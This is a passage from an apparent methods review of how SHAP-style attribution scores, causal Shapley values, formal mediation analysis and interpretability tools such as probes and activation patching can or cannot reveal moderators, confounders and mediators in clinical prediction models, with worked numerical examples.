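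In 2022, Crabbé and colleagues ran an early test of whether importance scores identify moderators, the variables that change a treatment's effect. They took real covariates from four datasets and simulated the treatments and outcomes, so they knew which variables were moderators. They trained several kinds of neural network to estimate the conditional average treatment effect, scored the variables with integrated gradients, and measured what share of the total importance went to the true moderators.

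When moderation was weak compared with prognosis, all the networks assigned less importance to moderators and more to prognostic variables. Researchers usually expect weak moderation in practice. The S-learner was the worst at identifying moderators, yet its CATE estimates had the smallest errors when moderation was weak. Crabbé and colleagues explain that a method can achieve a small error in this setting by predicting almost no effect for anyone. A low error is therefore not evidence that a model has found the right moderators.

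They also simulated doctors who preferentially treat the patients likely to benefit most. Moderators were harder to find under this bias than under other kinds of biased treatment assignment, probably because they then vary less within the treated and untreated groups. A popular technique that makes the network represent the two groups similarly could make this problem much worse.

Sechidis and colleagues (2025) simulated trials in which the treatment effect was the same for every patient. Each trial had 500 patients and 30 covariates, 22 numerical and 8 categorical, so an unbiased method would rank each covariate first in about 3.3% of trials. When they fitted a random forest to the DR-learner's pseudo-outcomes and ranked the covariates by SHAP, some continuous covariates came first in about 15% of trials, and the categorical ones came first least often.

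They attribute this bias to the forest rather than to SHAP. The forest can split a continuous variable such as age at many points, which gives it more chances to fit noise than a yes-or-no variable does. The SHAP values then correctly reflect the forest's reliance on the continuous variable. The causal forest's own importance measure had the same bias: in three of the four scenarios, it never ranked a categorical variable first in 500 runs. Combining a forest that chooses its splits by statistical tests with permutation importance removed the bias.

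The causal forest nevertheless estimated the size of the effects most accurately. As in the 2022 benchmark, the method that estimated benefit most accurately did not rank moderators best.

*Evaluation of machine-learning models to measure individualized treatment effects* (2025) used different methods to measure feature importance: SHAP on the predicted gain in survival for neural networks, and regression coefficients and tree-based measures for other models. The scores had no common scale, so it compared only the feature rankings on its three cancer datasets.

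### Testing whether a variable is a moderator

A ranking always has a first place, even if nothing moderates the effect, so researchers also need a test. Hines and colleagues define a variable's importance as the part of the variation in the treatment effect that only this variable can explain:

importance = [variance of τ(all variables) − variance of τ(all variables except this one)] / variance of τ(all variables)

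In the drug example, the biomarker scores 1 and age scores 0. The definition doesn't depend on a particular fitted model, so the scores describe the patients rather than the algorithm.

The formula is a *leave-one-out* measure. A *keep-one-in* measure compares the effect given one variable with the overall average effect, and Shapley values average a variable's contribution over all sets of other variables. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke, 2026) lists cases in which these measures disagree. If two moderators are almost duplicates, leave-one-out gives both a score near 0 because either can replace the other. Keep-one-in gives a score near 0 to any variable that matters only in combination with others. Shapley values handle many of these cases better, but they also shrink when a variable correlates with many others.

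Testing for zero importance is difficult because importance can't be negative, and the usual formulas for confidence intervals can fail at the lowest possible value. Morzywołek and colleagues solve this by smoothing the importance scores across similar patients before testing them. In simulations with 250 to 2,000 patients, their tests controlled the rate of false positives but often missed real moderators in the smaller samples.

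They applied the tests to 597 people with a previous coronavirus infection, 305 of whom had received a Covid-19 vaccine and 292 a placebo. The outcome was the level of antibodies against an Omicron variant on day 43. They found evidence with the keep-one-in and Shapley measures that country and initial antibody level moderated the vaccine's effect. People with low initial levels gained more, which makes biological sense because the body limits how many antibodies it produces. Country may reflect earlier exposure to Omicron, so the vaccine may work the same in Japan and Ghana for people with the same history of infection.

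Simpler models allow exact importance scores with a measure of uncertainty. *B-SLIM* (2026) models the CATE as a weighted sum of variables and products of two variables, so its Shapley values can be calculated from a formula. It splits each Shapley value into the part due to the variable alone and the part due to its interactions with other variables.

### A confounder can have zero importance

Suppose doctors in the example give the drug to 80% of old patients and 20% of young ones, regardless of the biomarker. Deaths are then 39% among treated patients and 26% among untreated patients. The drug therefore appears to cause 13 deaths per 100 patients, although it prevents 5 on average. Age causes this entire error of 18 percentage points, but its importance for the CATE is 0 because it raises the risk equally with and without the drug. An analyst who dropped age because of its low score would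 make this error.

*ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate score for this purpose. For each set of variables, the method calculates how far the observed difference between treated and untreated patients, adjusted only for that set, is from the causal effect. It then uses the Shapley formula to divide the total bias among the variables. In the example, age would get all 0.18 and the biomarker 0.

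In simulations with 17 variables, the method consistently ranked the five true confounders highest. On data from a randomized HIV trial, all the scores were close to 0, as they should be. In a study of intensive-care patients, some of whom had a catheter placed in the heart, a score for severity of illness was among the likely confounders. Severity influences both the decision to use the catheter and the risk of death.

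But the calculation treats the estimate that adjusts for every recorded variable as the true causal effect. It therefore divides up only the confounding from recorded variables and can't detect an unrecorded confounder.

This limitation matters for studies such as *A pseudo-outcome-based framework to analyze treatment heterogeneity in survival data* (Bo, Jeong and colleagues, 2024), which followed 1,903 children and young people after an emergency visit for asthma. Of these, 471 had received a written action plan, and 1,368 returned to the emergency department during follow-up. Among patients with a flu vaccination, those with a plan went longer before returning (p = 0.013), while among unvaccinated patients the difference was not significant. Bo and colleagues treat this as a reason to investigate further with CATE models and SHAP.

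A significant result in one group and a nonsignificant one in another doesn't establish that the effects differ. The plans weren't randomly assigned, and white patients received them more often than Black patients (27.0% vs. 22.7%). Families who got a plan may also have differed in ways the records don't show, such as how closely they follow medical advice. Flu vaccination could also be a sign of how closely a family follows that advice.

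### What randomization settles and what it doesn't

Sechidis and colleagues avoided confounding of the treatment by pooling five randomized trials of secukinumab, a drug for psoriatic arthritis. The data covered 1,937 patients and 70 covariates, and the outcome was a 50% improvement in symptoms after 16 weeks. An overall test gave strong evidence that the effect varied between patients (p = 0.00002). The top-ranked moderator was C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, followed by age and a protein called beta-defensin 2. Patients with higher C-reactive protein benefited more.

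Sechidis and colleagues find it reassuring that earlier analyses found the same three moderators, but those analyses used most of the same trials, so they are not independent confirmation. The overall test shows only that some moderation exists, not that the ranking is right. Because the trials randomized only the drug, they can't show that changing a patient's C-reactive protein level would change the drug's benefit.

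Randomized trials also usually have too few patients to detect interactions, because researchers plan them to be just large enough to detect the average effect. In *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects*, Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2025) tested 17 methods on two unusually large trials of aspirin after a stroke, which enrolled 19,435 and 21,106 patients. The methods included S-, T- and DR-learners, causal forests and two deep-learning methods.

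They trained each method on two thirds of a trial's patients and tested it on the rest. In the training data, patients for whom a T-learner predicted harm from aspirin did worse with it than without it, and those for whom it predicted benefit did better. This pattern disappeared in the test data. Random forests and causal forests separated the two groups more sharply in training, but that separation also disappeared in the test data. Training on one trial and testing on the other didn't help, and none of the 17 methods gave reliable results.

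Chen and colleagues partly judge the methods by whether certain scores come close to 1. This is too strict, because one of these scores measures how well a method ranks patients by their observed benefit, and chance in individual outcomes would keep even a perfect method well below 1. The pattern's disappearance in new patients is much stronger evidence. It would have been easy to miss, because the estimated effects covered a similar range in the training and test data, and many studies stop after plotting that range.

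One possible explanation is that aspirin's effect hardly depends on the 16 to 19 characteristics the methods used, so the methods fitted noise. Another is that the effect does depend on them, but too weakly to detect even with 20,000 patients. In either case, importance scores from any of these models would still have ranked one characteristic as the top moderator.

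## Can attribution scores show mediation?

Mediation depends on one predictor affecting another. A prediction model's fitted function can contain interactions between predictors, but it has no equation for how one affects another. Several newer scores are meant to make up for this by adding a causal diagram of the features to the calculation.

### One patient and two causal diagrams

Let G be a score for the activity of certain genes in a patient's tumor, and let D be a score for how far the disease has advanced. Both are standardized to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Patients with a given G therefore have an average D of 0.8 × G, and patients with a given D have an average G of 0.8 × D. A model predicts a risk score of 0.5D and doesn't use G.

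For a patient with G = 2 and D = 1.6, the model predicts 0.8, compared with an average prediction of 0. Marginal SHAP, which ignores the correlation between features, gives 0 to G and 0.8 to D. Conditional SHAP accounts for the correlation. Patients with G = 2 have an average D of 1.6, so revealing either value first raises the expected prediction to 0.8, and revealing the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.4.

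At least two causal diagrams fit these numbers. In one, gene activity advances the disease and the disease worsens the outcome, so D is a mediator. In the other, the advancing disease changes gene activity and also worsens the outcome, so D is a confounder and G has no effect on the outcome. If D affects the outcome as strongly as the model predicts, a drug that lowered G by 1 would lower the risk score by 0.4 under the first diagram but would not change it under the second.

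The table shows the scores for G and D, in that order. The last two rows use methods that take the diagram into account.

| Method | G causes D | D causes G |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0 and 0.8 | 0 and 0.8 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 0.8 and 0 | 0 and 0.8 |
| Causal Shapley values | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0 and 0.8 |

Neither kind of SHAP distinguishes the mediator from the confounder, and no other score could do so from the same information. Suppose that in one process D equals 0.8G plus normally distributed noise, and in another G equals 0.8D plus such noise. With the right amount of noise, both processes produce exactly the same distribution of patients. The model is the same too, so any score that depends only on the model and the records must also be the same, however many patients the data include.

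The last two methods give different scores for the two diagrams only because the analyst specified which way the arrow points, and the analyst needs other evidence to know that.

### Asymmetric Shapley values

Ordinary SHAP reveals a patient's features in every possible order. *Asymmetric Shapley Values* (Frye, Feige and Rowat, 2019) proposed using only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If G causes D, G must be revealed first. Revealing G raises the expected prediction from 0 to 0.8, and then revealing D adds nothing, so G gets all the credit. If D causes G instead, D gets all the credit.

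The method drops the symmetry axiom, under which two features that add the same information must receive equal scores. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains that this axiom can hide a known causal relationship, because it treats a cause and its effect as equals. The other axioms still hold, so the scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

The method doesn't require a complete diagram. Suppose an analyst knows that G causes D but doesn't know where age belongs. The method then averages over the three of the six possible orders that put G before D: G, D, age; G, age, D; and age, G, D. An analyst who knows only that one feature precedes all the others can put it first and average over every order of the rest.

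For linear models with two features, van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, derived what the scores measure. If the model is β₁G + β₂D, G causes D, and their correlation is γ, then

score of G = (β₁ + β₂γ) × G

score of D = β₂ × (D − γG)

The score of G combines a direct part, β₁, with an indirect part through D, β₂γ. It corresponds to the total effect c′ + a × b in MacKinnon and colleagues' equations. The score of D reflects only the difference between the patient's D and the value we would expect from G. For example, a patient with G = 2 and D = 0 has a prediction of 0, but G scores 0.8 and D scores −0.8 because the disease is less advanced than we would expect from the gene activity.

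Since G's score is a sum, it can't show mediation even if the arrow is correct. A second model that predicts 0.4G and ignores D also predicts 0.8 for our original patient, and its asymmetric scores are again 0.8 for G and 0 for D. But G affects this model's prediction only directly, rather than only through D as in the first model.

The scores can also change when an analyst adds an arrow that makes no difference to the data. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a model that depends entirely on an interaction. The same thing happens in the earlier model of recovery, 0.5 + 0.4TB, where the treatment T and the biomarker B are independent. For a treated patient with the biomarker, T and B each have a SHAP value of 0.2. If an analyst draws an arrow from B to T, B must be revealed before T. Revealing B alone doesn't change the expected prediction,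 so B's value drops to 0 and T's rises to 0.4, even though B has no effect on T.

### Causal Shapley values

Heskes and colleagues keep all the orders and instead change how the method fills in the unrevealed features. Conditional SHAP takes them from patients who happen to have the revealed values. Causal Shapley values take them from the distribution that would result if someone set the revealed features to those values:

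v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

The "do" stands for an intervention, which removes the influence of a feature's usual causes. If G causes D, setting G to 2 raises the average D to 1.6 and the expected prediction to 0.8. G and D then score 0.4 each, as in conditional SHAP. If D causes G, setting G leaves D at its average of 0, so G never changes the expected prediction and scores 0.

G would also have a causal score of 0 if G and D shared an unmeasured cause, such as an inherited gene variant. Asymmetric Shapley values can't represent this case. Neither feature comes before the other, so the method permits both orders and assigns 0.4 to each, even though G has no effect.

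Causal Shapley values therefore need more information from the analyst. *shapr* (2025), a software package that computes both kinds of score, lets users group features whose order they don't know. For causal Shapley values, users must also state whether the correlations within each group come from a hidden common cause. If they answer no, the method assumes that the features in the group influence one another.

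The method can also split each score into a direct and an indirect part. For each order, the direct part is the change in the expected prediction when the feature takes the patient's value but the distribution of the unrevealed features stays as it was. The indirect part is the further change when those features respond. In our example, with G causing D, the calculation goes as follows:

- *G first:* the model doesn't use G, so the direct part is 0. The average D then rises from 0 to 1.6, which adds an indirect part of 0.8.
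- *G second:* D is already fixed at 1.6, so both parts are 0.
- *D first:* the model uses D, so the direct part is 0.8. G may have any value without affecting the prediction, so the indirect part is 0.
- *D second:* G has already raised the expected prediction to 0.8, so both parts are 0.

Averaged over the two orders, G's score of 0.4 is entirely indirect and D's score of 0.4 is entirely direct. This distinguishes the model 0.5D from the model 0.4G, in which G's score would be 0.8 and entirely direct. If the analyst is sure of the diagram, this split comes closer to showing mediation than any score discussed so far.

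There are still two reasons not to read the indirect part as the size of a mediated effect. First, raising G from 0 to 2 changes the expected prediction by 0.8 through D, but the indirect part is only 0.4 because D is fixed before G in half of the orders. Second, the split describes the model's prediction, not the patient's outcome. If G and D were almost perfectly correlated, one accurate network might rely on G and another on D. The first would show a direct effect of G and the second an indirect one, even though the disease was the same.

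Heskes and colleagues tested the method on bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., where the season affects the temperature. They compared a day in October with a day in December, both with temperatures of about 13 °C and predictions of just over 6,000 rentals. Marginal SHAP explained both predictions almost entirely by temperature, while asymmetric Shapley values explained them mostly by season. Causal Shapley values credited both temperature and season, which reflects that 13 °C is warm for December. Heskes and colleagues find this the most natural explanation, but they accept that the best choice may depend on the context and call for user studies.

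### Genes and tumor stage in colorectal cancer

Van de Wiel and colleagues developed their version of asymmetric Shapley values for a common problem in cancer research. When researchers add thousands of gene measurements to a model that already includes tumor stage, predictions often improve very little. The genes may then look irrelevant even if they affect the outcome by advancing the disease.

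van de Wiel and colleagues used data from 845 patients with colorectal cancer, 253 of whom had a relapse or another event that ended relapse-free survival. They trained models on 676 patients and tested them on the other 169. The genetic features were the activity of 500 genes, a standard classification of tumors into four molecular subtypes, and a summary described below. The other features were tumor stage, age, gender and the side of the bowel where the tumor was located.

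The best model, a random forest adapted to this mixture of features, had a C-index of 0.754. The C-index is the share of comparable patient pairs that the model ranks in the correct order of risk, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. Without the genetic features, the model's C-index fell only to 0.731.

They then used Shapley values to divide the difference between 0.5 and 0.754 among the features. The symmetric version treats all features alike, while the asymmetric one assumes that genes affect tumor stage.

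| Feature | Symmetric share | Asymmetric share |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | 0.130 | 0.173 |
| Tumor stage | 0.091 | 0.062 |
| Age | 0.021 | 0.010 |
| Gender | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Tumor site | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Total above 0.5 | 0.254 | 0.254 |

Treating stage as a mediator raises the genes' share of the total from about half to about two thirds. Both columns use the same model, patients and predictions, so the whole increase comes from assuming that the genes affect stage.

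About a third of the increase came from age, gender and tumor site, although the new arrow linked only genes and stage. This is probably a side effect of restricting the orders. If genes must come before stage, they also come before age more often, and so receive more of the credit that genes and age share.

The subtype classification and the summary accounted for most of the increase within the genetic features. Their joint share rose from 0.053 to 0.091, while that of the 500 genes rose only from 0.076 to 0.082. Van de Wiel and colleagues attribute this to the way the forest was tuned, which restricts the 500 genes more heavily. But they had also created the summary by training another random forest to predict tumor stage from gene activity. A feature designed to resemble stage can easily receive importance that would otherwise go to stage once it has to come first.

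They also cite individual patients' scores as evidence of mediation. The genes' asymmetric scores differed strongly between tumor stages (p = 4.3 × 10⁻⁹), and the symmetric scores differed less (p = 0.0014). They reason that the scores would differ by stage only if stage were a mediator. The G and D example contradicts this. When G is placed first, its asymmetric score is 0.4 × G for every patient, and that score correlates with D whether G causes D, D causes G or something else causes both.

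The direction of causation is also uncertain in this dataset. Inherited variants are present long before a tumor, but gene activity inside a tumor can change as the cancer advances. Some of the measured activity may therefore result from the disease's progress.

Van de Wiel and colleagues warn against interpreting the scores causally without further assumptions. They chose asymmetric Shapley values partly because causal Shapley values and formal mediation analysis require information about how genes relate to features such as age and tumor site, and this information is often missing in clinical prediction.

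They call the small drop from 0.754 to 0.731 misleading as a measure of the genes' importance. That criticism is fair for research into the causes of relapse. But for a hospital that already knows each patient's stage and wants to know whether a gene test would improve its predictions, the drop of 0.023 is a more direct measure than the share of 0.173. The size of the drop is uncertain, though, because there were only 169 test patients.

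### Probabilistic causal impact

In September 2026, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, proposed a score that starts from a causal model instead of a prediction model. A causal model has an equation for each variable, with the variable's direct causes and random noise as inputs, so an analyst can simulate what would happen if one variable changed. The score, probabilistic causal impact, measures how far a variable was responsible for what happened in one particular case. The calculation repeats these steps many times:

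1. Draw random noise for the model. Choose one or more suspected causes, and choose other variables to hold at their actual values.
2. Run the model with the suspected causes at their actual values.
3. Run it again with the same noise and the same held variables, but give the suspected causes different values.
4. Subtract the first run's distance from the actual outcome from the second run's distance.

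The average result is high if changing the cause moves the outcome away from what happened and keeping the cause reproduces it. Urbaniak and colleagues also allow other scoring rules in the last step.

The method is relevant to mediation because it can hold variables fixed. Suppose G causes D and the outcome is 0.5D, without noise. Changing our patient's G from 2 to 0 lowers D from 1.6 to 0 and the outcome from 0.8 to 0. If we hold D at 1.6 while changing G, the outcome stays at 0.8. G's effect disappears when D is fixed, so all of it must pass through D.

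Urbaniak and colleagues tested this on a simulated chain in which X affects M and M affects Y, with noise at each step. X has no direct effect on Y. In a case where all three variables equal 1, they obtained the following results for X:

- Changing X while M could respond gave a score of 0.320.
- Changing X while holding M fixed gave 0.
- Changing X and M together gave 0.425.

The test of mediation is the contrast between 0.320 and 0. The published score for X, 0.186, averages these results with a zero for the configuration that doesn't change X. The published score for M is 0.319. Urbaniak and colleagues count M's higher score as a success because M affects Y directly, though they acknowledge that ranking the direct cause first is only a convention. The ranking alone wouldn't establish mediation, since two separate causes of different strengths would also get different scores.

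They compare these results with SHAP and causal Shapley values, both of which give X and M 0.25 each, and conclude that SHAP-based methods merge direct and indirect effects. This is true of the total scores, but the comparison omits Heskes and colleagues' split into direct and indirect effects, which would classify X's 0.25 as entirely indirect and M's as entirely direct.

The advantage is clearer when a model predicts a cause from its effects, as diagnostic models often do. Urbaniak and colleagues also predicted X from M and Y. The causal Shapley value of M was 0.357, because a high M raises the prediction of X. Its probabilistic causal impact was 0, because changing M doesn't change X.

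To gain this advantage, the analyst must supply a full causal model, including every equation and the distribution of the noise. Urbaniak and colleagues state that errors in this model lead to systematically wrong scores and that an analyst could not detect the errors from the scores. In the G and D example, an analyst who wrote the equations with G causing D would find that D is a mediator, while one who wrote them with D causing G would find that G has no effect. The two sets of equations would fit the records equally well.

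### Formal mediation analysis

Statisticians who study mediation usually define the effects first, then state the assumptions under which data can reveal them. Let M(a) be the value a patient's mediator would have under treatment a, where 1 means treated and 0 untreated. Y(a, m) is the outcome under treatment a if the mediator had the value m. The two main quantities are

natural direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]

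natural indirect effect = E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))]

The direct effect compares treatment with no treatment while each patient's mediator stays at its untreated value. The indirect effect compares the mediator's treated value with its untreated value while every patient receives treatment. The two effects add up to the total effect.

In a hypothetical example, a drug lowers the share of patients with high blood pressure from 60% to 20%. The risk of stroke depends on both the drug and blood pressure:

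| | Normal blood pressure | High blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Without the drug | 10% | 30% |
| With the drug | 10% | 20% |

If these differences are causal, the average risk is 22% without the drug and 12% with it. If patients took the drug but kept their untreated blood pressure, the risk would be 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16%. The direct effect is therefore a reduction of 6 percentage points and the indirect effect a reduction of 4, so blood pressure mediates 40% of the benefit.

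*Causal knowledge graph analysis identifies adverse drug effects* uses another common definition, which measures the indirect effect without the treatment, as E[Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))]. In the example this gives a reduction from 22% to 14%, so by this definition blood pressure mediates 80% of the benefit. The two definitions give different results because the drug also makes high blood pressure less dangerous, which is moderation. A paper that reports a "proportion mediated" needs to state which definition it uses.

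Nobody can observe Y(1, M(0)), the outcome of a treated patient with an untreated mediator. *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?* gives the standard formula for estimating its average from data:

E[Y(a, M(a′))] = Σ over c and m of E[Y | a, m, c] × P(m | a′, c) × P(c)

Here c stands for the patient's other recorded characteristics. The first factor is an ordinary prediction model for the outcome, and the second models how the mediator depends on the treatment. The formula is valid only if the records include every important common cause of any two of the treatment, mediator and outcome.

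Randomizing the treatment satisfies the first two conditions but not the third, because patients given the same treatment still differ in the mediator for other reasons. *Causal Mediation Analysis of the Effects of Pain Education on Disability*, based on a randomized trial in people with chronic low back pain, therefore adjusted for age, sex and the initial levels of pain, disability and the mediator. It also had to assume that the treatment didn't affect any common cause of the mediator and the outcome.

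A single unmeasured confounder can make a mediation analysis show an indirect effect that doesn't exist. Suppose that, in a randomized trial, a drug lowers a marker of inflammation by 10 points but has no effect on the risk of death. Frailty raises both the marker and the risk, but nobody recorded it. Among patients with the same treatment, each extra point of the marker is associated with a risk 0.2 percentage points higher. The analysis multiplies −10 by 0.2 and estimates that the drug lowers the risk by 2 percentage points through inflammation. Because the total effect is 0, it also estimates a direct harm of 2 percentage points. Both estimates are wrong, even though treatment was randomized and the outcome model predicts well.

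In *Decomposing Discrimination*, a study of mortgage applications, Rajamanickam (2026) claims that *interventional effects* avoid this problem. These effects are defined by giving each person a mediator value drawn at random from comparable people in one of the treatment groups. They are useful when the treatment affects a common cause of the mediator and outcome. But the inflammation example meets all of Rajamanickam's conditions, and the proposed formula would still return an indirect effect of −2 points instead of 0. Estimating interventional effects also requires researchers to measure the common causes of the mediator and outcome.

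### Estimating mediated effects with machine learning

Machine learning can help estimate the effect once researchers have defined it and accepted the assumptions. *Interpersonal Communication and Maternal Behavioral Practice* lists the models an analysis may need for the outcome, the mediator and the probability of treatment. Flexible models can capture curves and interactions that a simple regression would miss. But their training minimizes prediction error, so inserting their predictions directly into the formula can bias the estimate of the indirect effect.

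Two techniques reduce this bias. One adds a correction based on the patients' actual outcomes, as the doubly robust learner does for treatment effects. The other, *cross-fitting*, trains the models on some patients and calculates the effects on others. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Panel Data with Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2026) compared an estimator that used such techniques with a naive one based on the same learning method, in simulations with repeated measurements. The naive estimator's 95% confidence intervals contained the true natural indirect effect in only about 20% of the simulations, even though it estimated direct effects reasonably well. The corrected estimator's intervals contained the true value 94% to 95% of the time for all the effects.

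*Efficient and flexible causal mediation with time-varying mediators, treatments, and confounders* (2022) applied such methods to two treatments for opioid addiction, extended-release naltrexone and buprenorphine-naloxone. The outcome was illicit opioid use in the fourth week of treatment, and the suspected mediator was craving. The analysis used cross-fitting and combined several learning algorithms, including boosted trees. It estimated interventional effects as if nobody had dropped out.

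Starting naltrexone instead of buprenorphine would reduce the risk of illicit use by 8.8 percentage points through routes other than craving (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 12.9). This is plausible because naltrexone blocks opioid receptors, which can make opioid use less rewarding even for a patient who still craves the drug. The estimate still depends on having measured the factors that affect both craving and drug use, which could include stress or unstable housing.

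The same approach can handle several mediators together. *General targeted machine learning for modern causal mediation analysis* (2024) studied how far pain treatment explains the higher risk of opioid use disorder among people with chronic pain. It compared 67,438 Medicaid patients who had chronic pain with 1.7 million who had neither chronic pain nor a physical disability. The mediators were 11 features of their treatment, such as opioid dose and the number of prescribers. Analyzing the 11 together removes the need to decide which affects which, but the result can't identify one practice as the cause.

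Other methods replace the usual assumptions with different ones. *Difference-in-Differences for Mediation Analysis Using Double Machine Learning* (Huber and Oberhänsli, 2026) compares changes over time to estimate how much health insurance affects general health through routine checkups. It relies on *parallel trends*, the assumption that comparable groups would have changed by the same amount had they not differed in treatment or mediator. This allows for unmeasured differences between people if the effect of those differences on health stays constant over time.

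Average effects don't show what happened to one patient. *Mediated probabilities of causation* (Rubinstein, Cuellar and Malinsky, 2025) defines the probability that an exposure caused a patient's bad outcome through a mediator, and the probability that it did so directly. Probabilistic causal impact has a similar purpose, but this paper gives conditions under which data can identify the probabilities, so the analyst doesn't have to write down every equation. The method applies only when the exposure, mediator and outcome are all binary.

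### Using importance scores to choose mediators

Some clinical papers explicitly state the limits of SHAP. In *Interpretable machine learning identifies a clinically inferred inflammasome-associated inflammatory injury phenotype*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 82 children with adenovirus pneumonia. Fever duration and an inflammation index had the highest SHAP values in their model of severe disease, but they write that these values are not evidence that a variable causes or mediates the disease. Their caution is justified because they measured fever over the whole illness, and a long fever may be a result of severe pneumonia as well as a sign of what led to it.

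Other studies use importance scores to choose variables for a separate mediation analysis. *Key factors and serial mediation analysis of anxiety and depression*, a survey of university students, selected variables that stood out in both regression and machine-learning models, then estimated indirect associations among them. It measured all the variables at the same time, so it doesn't claim to establish their causal order.

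Even as a first step, this kind of selection can remove the variables that a mediation analysis needs. A mediator often receives the importance that would otherwise go to its cause, as hypertension did with smoking in Carriero and colleagues' simulation. In the G and D example, marginal SHAP gives G a score of 0 whichever diagram is correct. A researcher who kept only the important features would drop G, the cause whose effect D might mediate.

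## Can the mechanism be read inside the network?

Formal mediation analysis has to estimate what would happen to a treated patient whose mediator kept its untreated value. In a neural network, an analyst can compute the equivalent directly by setting a hidden unit to the value it would have for a different input and running the rest of the network. *Mechanistic interpretability* uses this kind of access to work out how a network computes its output.

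Most of this research concerns language models, but many clinical models now have the same design, the *transformer*. A transformer splits a clinical note or health record into *tokens* (parts of words, or events such as a blood test) and computes a long list of numbers for each token at every layer. These numbers are the network's internal activity, which researchers study mainly with probes, activation patching and sparse autoencoders.

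### Probes

A *probe* is a simple model, usually a logistic regression, that predicts a concept, such as a diagnosis, from a network's internal activity. The analyst runs the network on patients whose diagnoses are known, records the activity at one layer and trains the probe on it, leaving the network unchanged. If the probe works on new patients, the activity contains information about the concept.

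*MiGHT-EHR* (2026) applied probes to a transformer that uses health records to predict outcomes such as death. The probe for circulatory disease had an AUROC of 0.785, while the one for injury and poisoning reached only 0.604, even though this was the most common group of diagnoses. A network may therefore represent a common condition poorly.

In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) tested eleven open language models on up to 8,617 hospital discharge summaries. Medical coders had assigned each summary a main diagnosis, which the researchers grouped into 17 broad categories, such as respiratory disease. Probes for these categories had an average AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93 in ten of the eleven models.

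A probe can find information that the network never uses. Suppose one hidden unit equals a patient's age score, another equals the lactate score, and the output is 0.1 times the lactate unit. A probe can recover age perfectly from the first unit, yet age has no effect on the output. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (Conan, 2025) therefore separates observational tools such as probes, which show what a network encodes, from interventions, which test what it relies on.

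### Activation patching

To test whether the network uses the age unit, an analyst can give the unit another patient's value and see whether the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026) describes this method, *activation patching*, as three runs of a network:

1. Run a language model on a source text, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris".
2. Run it on a similar target text, such as "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
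3. Run it on the target text again, but replace the activity at one layer and token with the activity from the first run.

If the third answer shifts toward "Paris", the replaced activity was sufficient to change the answer in that context. This is a mediation analysis in which the input is the treatment, the replaced activity is the mediator and the output is the outcome.

Patching also has an ambiguity found in mediation analysis of patients. In the earlier stroke example, blood pressure mediated 40% or 80% of a drug's benefit, depending on the definition of the indirect effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the direction of patching makes the same difference. Suppose two hidden units, u₁ and u₂, both equal 1 for a patient with high lactate and 0 for a patient with normal lactate. The analyst can copy u₁ from the normal patient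 to the high-lactate patient, or the other way round.

| Output of the network | Drop when u₁ changes to 0 in the high-lactate patient | Rise when u₁ changes to 1 in the normal patient |
|---|---|---|
| The larger of u₁ and u₂ | 0 | 1 |
| u₁ × u₂ | 1 | 0 |

In the first network, u₂ is a backup, so removing u₁ alone changes nothing. In the second, u₁ has an effect only together with u₂. The first result minus the second is again the difference of differences, which here measures the interaction between u₁ and the rest of the network. It is −1 for the first network and +1 for the second. In real language models, the two directions of patching ranked components almost identically when the inputs differed by one word (a rank correlation of 0.996), but the correlation fell as low as 0.10 when the inputs were less similar. Two real patients usually differ in many variables, so patching between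 them would probably produce large interactions too.

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, used patching on OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open language model. When they asked it to describe a typical patient with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, 98% of the patients it described were women, compared with about 64% of real patients in the United States. They recorded the activity at the word "Male" in "The patient is Male" and inserted it at the end of the disease's name. The effect was strongest at layer 18. Inserting the activity at its original strength did not change the patient's gender, but doubling the strength made every patient male and hardly changed the rest of the description. Race was harder to change, and information about it was spread over more layers.

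They then took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, removed the references to gender, patched "male" or "female" activity into the model, and asked it whether the patient was at risk of depression. The patched activity influenced the model's answers, an effect on clinical prediction that a probe could not have shown.

The doubling makes it less certain that the model normally works this way. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026), a survey of 138 studies, discusses a case in which patching succeeds through a route that the network doesn't otherwise use. Suppose one unit is 1 for men and −1 for women but has no connection to the output, while a second unit affects the output but is always 0. Patching the two along a combined direction can move a woman's values from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). This activates the second unit and changes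 the output, even though gender didn't affect the output before. In the OLMo experiments, activity taken from the words "prostate cancer" also made patients male. This supports the view that the model infers gender from diseases, but the activity again had to be amplified.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and patching work best when the analyst already has a concept in mind. It is hard to find out which concepts a network represents by looking at its hidden units one by one, because each usually responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites the first network's activity as a larger set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* contrasts this with ordinary autoencoders, which compress data into fewer numbers.

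Let h be the network's activity for one token. The autoencoder computes an activity zⱼ for each of its units and uses them to reconstruct h:

ĥ = b + Σ zⱼ × dⱼ

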